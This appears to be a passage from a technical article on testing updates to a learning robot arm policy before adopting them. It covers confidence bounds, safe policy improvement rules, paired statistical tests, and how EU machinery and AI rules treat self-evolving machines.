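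Trials without control show only how the new version responds to situations that the old version reaches. If the new version would drift to the left over two seconds, the recording can't show what it would do next, because the arm never went there. This is another case of covariate shift. When the two versions' commands differ, the trial also doesn't show which version is right, and after a useful correction the commands should differ at the raised shelf. These trials can therefore rule out some bad updates, but a good result is not enough to accept one.

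### What a row of successes proves

Eventually the updated model has to control the arm in tests while someone counts the failures. Suppose it places a cup successfully in all 20 test runs. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 20 successes in 20 runs is (1 − p)²⁰. That chance drops to 5% at p = 13.9%, so with 95% confidence the failure rate is at most 13.9%.

| Successes in a row | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
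|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

To show a failure rate below 1%, the robot needs 299 successes in a row. If it fails once, it needs 473 runs in total. A run in TIDE's bit task lasted about 32 seconds, so 299 runs would take 2.6 hours, not counting scene resets. There would not be enough time to test each of TIDE's versions to this standard before the next one arrived.

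The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and that the tests resemble real use. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), which describes a benchmark of factory tasks, notes that jobs within one run depend on what earlier jobs left behind. If the third cup tips over and blocks the shelf, the next three may also fail. Twenty runs of six cups therefore count as 20 observations, not 120. Sequential tests can save work by stopping as soon as the evidence is sufficient, but they need stricter limits than a single test at the end. An engineer who checks an ordinary test after every run and stops when the result looks good will accept too many bad updates.

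Choosing the checkpoint with the best test score can also mislead. If eight checkpoints each have a true success rate of 80% and each gets 20 test runs, there is an 84% chance that at least one of them succeeds in 18 or more. The chosen checkpoint therefore needs fresh test runs before its score can be trusted.

### Accepting an update only if it is no worse

Safe policy improvement turns such calculations into a decision rule. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) gives the usual requirement:

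Pr( V(new) ≥ V(old) − ζ ) > 1 − δ

V is a policy's average performance, such as the share of cups it places. ζ is the loss in performance that the engineers will accept, and δ is the risk of being wrong. With ζ = 0 and δ = 0.05, the engineers must be more than 95% confident that the new policy is at least as good as the old one.

In *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024), the program computes a lower confidence bound on the new policy's performance. The new policy replaces the current one only if that bound is higher than the current policy's performance.

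Suppose the old version places 80% of the cups, and the new one succeeds in 19 of 20 test runs, or 95%. The 95% lower confidence bound on the new version's success rate is 78.4%, which is below 80%, so the robot keeps the old version. If the new version had succeeded in all 20 runs, the bound would have been 86.1% and the new version would have taken over. If the engineers accept a loss of five points, the bound only has to exceed 75%, so 19 successes are enough.

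This calculation treats the old version's 80% as exact. If it came from 16 successes in 20 runs, the true rate could be as high as 93%. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) avoids the problem by computing a bound on the difference between the two policies. It splits the data so that each policy is tested only on recordings it wasn't trained on. In over 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the method adopted a worse policy no more than 5% of the time.

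The reliability of the bound also depends on how the program computes it. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) calls a method "semi-safe" if its guarantee needs an assumption that is reasonable but false. The driving system's bootstrap fits this description. It estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the test runs. If all 20 runs succeeded, every new sample contains only successes, so the bootstrap gives an upper bound of zero on the failure rate, while the exact calculation gives 13.9%.

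A program can in principle estimate a new policy's performance from recordings of the old one. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) estimates a new policy's safety this way before the policy is used. A common technique is to weight each recorded run by the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. These weights become extreme when runs are long. If the new policy is 5% more likely to take each of 100 recorded actions, the weight is 131, and if it is 5% less likely, the weight is 0.006. The estimate then depends almost entirely on a few runs, so robot teams usually have to test the new policy on the robot.

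A more cautious approach changes the policy only where there is enough evidence. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) describes a method that counts how often each action was recorded in each situation. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy must take that action exactly as often as the old one. With a threshold of ten, 12 recorded lifts at the raised shelf would be enough to allow a change there, but three at another shelf would not. The paper proves that, with high probability, the new policy is at most slightly worse than the old one. But the method relies on counting repeats of the same situation, and two camera images are practically never identical.

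A robot that updates often is protected only if the engineers also limit the total loss. If the rule allows each update to lose up to five points, eight updates can lose 40 points without breaking it. If all eight candidates are worse and each independently has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 34% chance that at least one will pass. Comparing every candidate with one fixed, well-tested version prevents the losses from adding up, but a worse candidate can still occasionally pass.

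Because V is an average, a version that places more cups but sometimes swings one at a person's face may still pass. Engineers therefore need a separate test for dangerous failures, with a much lower limit.

### Comparing two versions fairly

A comparison is more precise if both versions face the same starting positions. Let b be the number of positions from which only the old version succeeds, and c the number from which only the new one does. Positions where both versions succeed or both fail don't help to tell them apart. For small samples, *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) uses the exact McNemar test:

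p = 2 · Σ C(b + c, i) / 2^(b + c), summed over i from 0 to the smaller of b and c

Here C(b + c, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of b + c. If the new version fixes six cases and breaks none, p = 2/64 = 0.031, below the usual limit of 0.05. If it fixes five and breaks one, p is 0.22.

Two rounds of tests can differ by chance even when every changed outcome favors the same round. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) ran an unedited policy twice from the same 16 simulated starting points. The policy succeeded 14 times in one round and 8 times in the other. Six starting points succeeded only in the better round and none only in the worse one, which gives an exact p-value of 0.031. In the paper's repeated tests of unchanged policies, at least 28% of the outcomes differed between rounds.

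According to the paper's formula, if 30% of the pairs differ, a test with 20 pairs needs a real change of about 34 percentage points to detect it 80% of the time. With 64 pairs, the change has to be 19 points, and detecting a change of 5 points takes about 940 pairs. TIDE's lead of one or two runs in 20, or 5 to 10 points, is far below what a test with 20 pairs can detect at that rate.

Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, ran a test large enough to distinguish improvement from chance. Their program leaves π0.5 unchanged but takes over for 40 steps when a simulated arm stalls, then hands back control. The same test design would work for comparing an old checkpoint with a new one.

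For each starting scene, the researchers ran the policy alone, then with the corrector, then alone again. The repeat showed how often the outcome changed without the corrector. They collected 972 pairs for each of four tasks, 3,888 in total. Before running the test scenes, they wrote down how they would judge the results.

In a hammering task, 63.5% of the runs that had failed without the corrector succeeded with it, but 43.2% also succeeded when they were simply repeated without it. An operator who puts the cup back where the robot has just failed and watches the updated version succeed can easily credit the update, though the robot might have succeeded without it.

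The corrector also spoiled 29.1% of the runs that had succeeded without it. The policy alone succeeded in 54.0% of all runs and failed in 46.0%, so the net gain was

0.635 × 46.0 − 0.291 × 54.0 = 13.5 percentage points

with a 95% interval from 9.4 to 17.7. On the other three tasks, the researchers detected no gain.

Sheng and colleagues then tried a much simpler method, in which a timer triggered a scripted movement back to where the arm had been 120 steps earlier, and the policy took over again. This gained 15.3 points. They do not conclude that the two methods are equally good, because their rule required the 90% interval for the difference to lie between −5 and +5 points, and only one of the four relevant intervals did. Still, moving the arm back is worth trying before retraining a policy that sometimes gets stuck.

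The unchanged policy's success rate also drifted, varying by 14.5 points over eleven rounds with identical code and scenes, more than the gain from the corrector. A team that compares a new checkpoint's score today with the old one's score from last week could therefore mistake drift for improvement. Both versions should be run in the same session, ideally alternating between them.

All these tests took place in simulation, where a program can restore a scene exactly. With a real arm, a person has to put the cup back in roughly the same place. Testing also takes much longer. At 32 seconds per run, testing 972 positions three times each would take about 26 hours of motion, so most teams will have to settle for detecting only large changes.

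### What the rules require after a change

Robot safety standards were developed for machines that stay the same after installation. Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014), in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, pointed out that under ISO/TS 15066, then a draft, the hardware, software, workplace and task were expected to be final before the robot started work. They argued that this conflicts with teaching a robot on the job, because someone would have to assess every newly learned task and the learning process itself, partly while the robot is running. A safe demonstration is not enough, since the robot may carry out the task with a different motion. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, includes much of ISO/TS 15066.

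According to the Northern Ireland Assembly, the European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, the Machinery Directive of 2006 remains in force.

The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change, made after the machine went on the market or into service, that meets all of these conditions:

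- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It calls for new guards or protective devices that require a change to the safety control system, or for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Whoever makes such a change must carry out a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a machine meets the safety requirements.

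If a manufacturer sells the cup arm as a robot that learns from corrections, an ordinary correction is a planned change, so it is not a substantial modification. Instead, the manufacturer has to assess the risks in advance. According to the regulation's recitals, this assessment should cover foreseen software updates and risks from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour. If a factory adds a system like TIDE to an arm that its manufacturer never meant to learn, the change is unplanned, but it is a substantial modification only if it also raises the risk and calls for protection of the listed kinds. By this definition, an update that cuts the success rate from 95% to 70% without endangering anyone is not a substantial modification.

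The rules are stricter when the safety component itself learns. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires an outside body to assess the conformity of safety components with fully or partly "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. A collision filter that retrains on the robot's own runs could fall into this category, while a task policy behind a fixed filter might not. Intertek (2025) notes that the regulation gives no explicit technical definition of self-evolving behaviour, so the boundary is unclear.

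The EU's AI Act now applies to machinery mostly indirectly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, leaves only a few of the Act's articles directly applicable to high-risk AI in machines. The European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) therefore describes the Machinery Regulation as the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

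The amendment also says that AI software that only improves performance or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A cup-carrying policy might therefore count as one if its failure could injure someone. The assessor would have to decide whether a reliable filter between the policy and the motors changes that.

The requirements the Commission must carry over include Article 15 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on the market. Their developers must reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. TIDE has this kind of feedback loop because it trains on its own accepted runs. If the operator accepts cups that stand too close to the shelf edge, the next checkpoint will learn to put them there.
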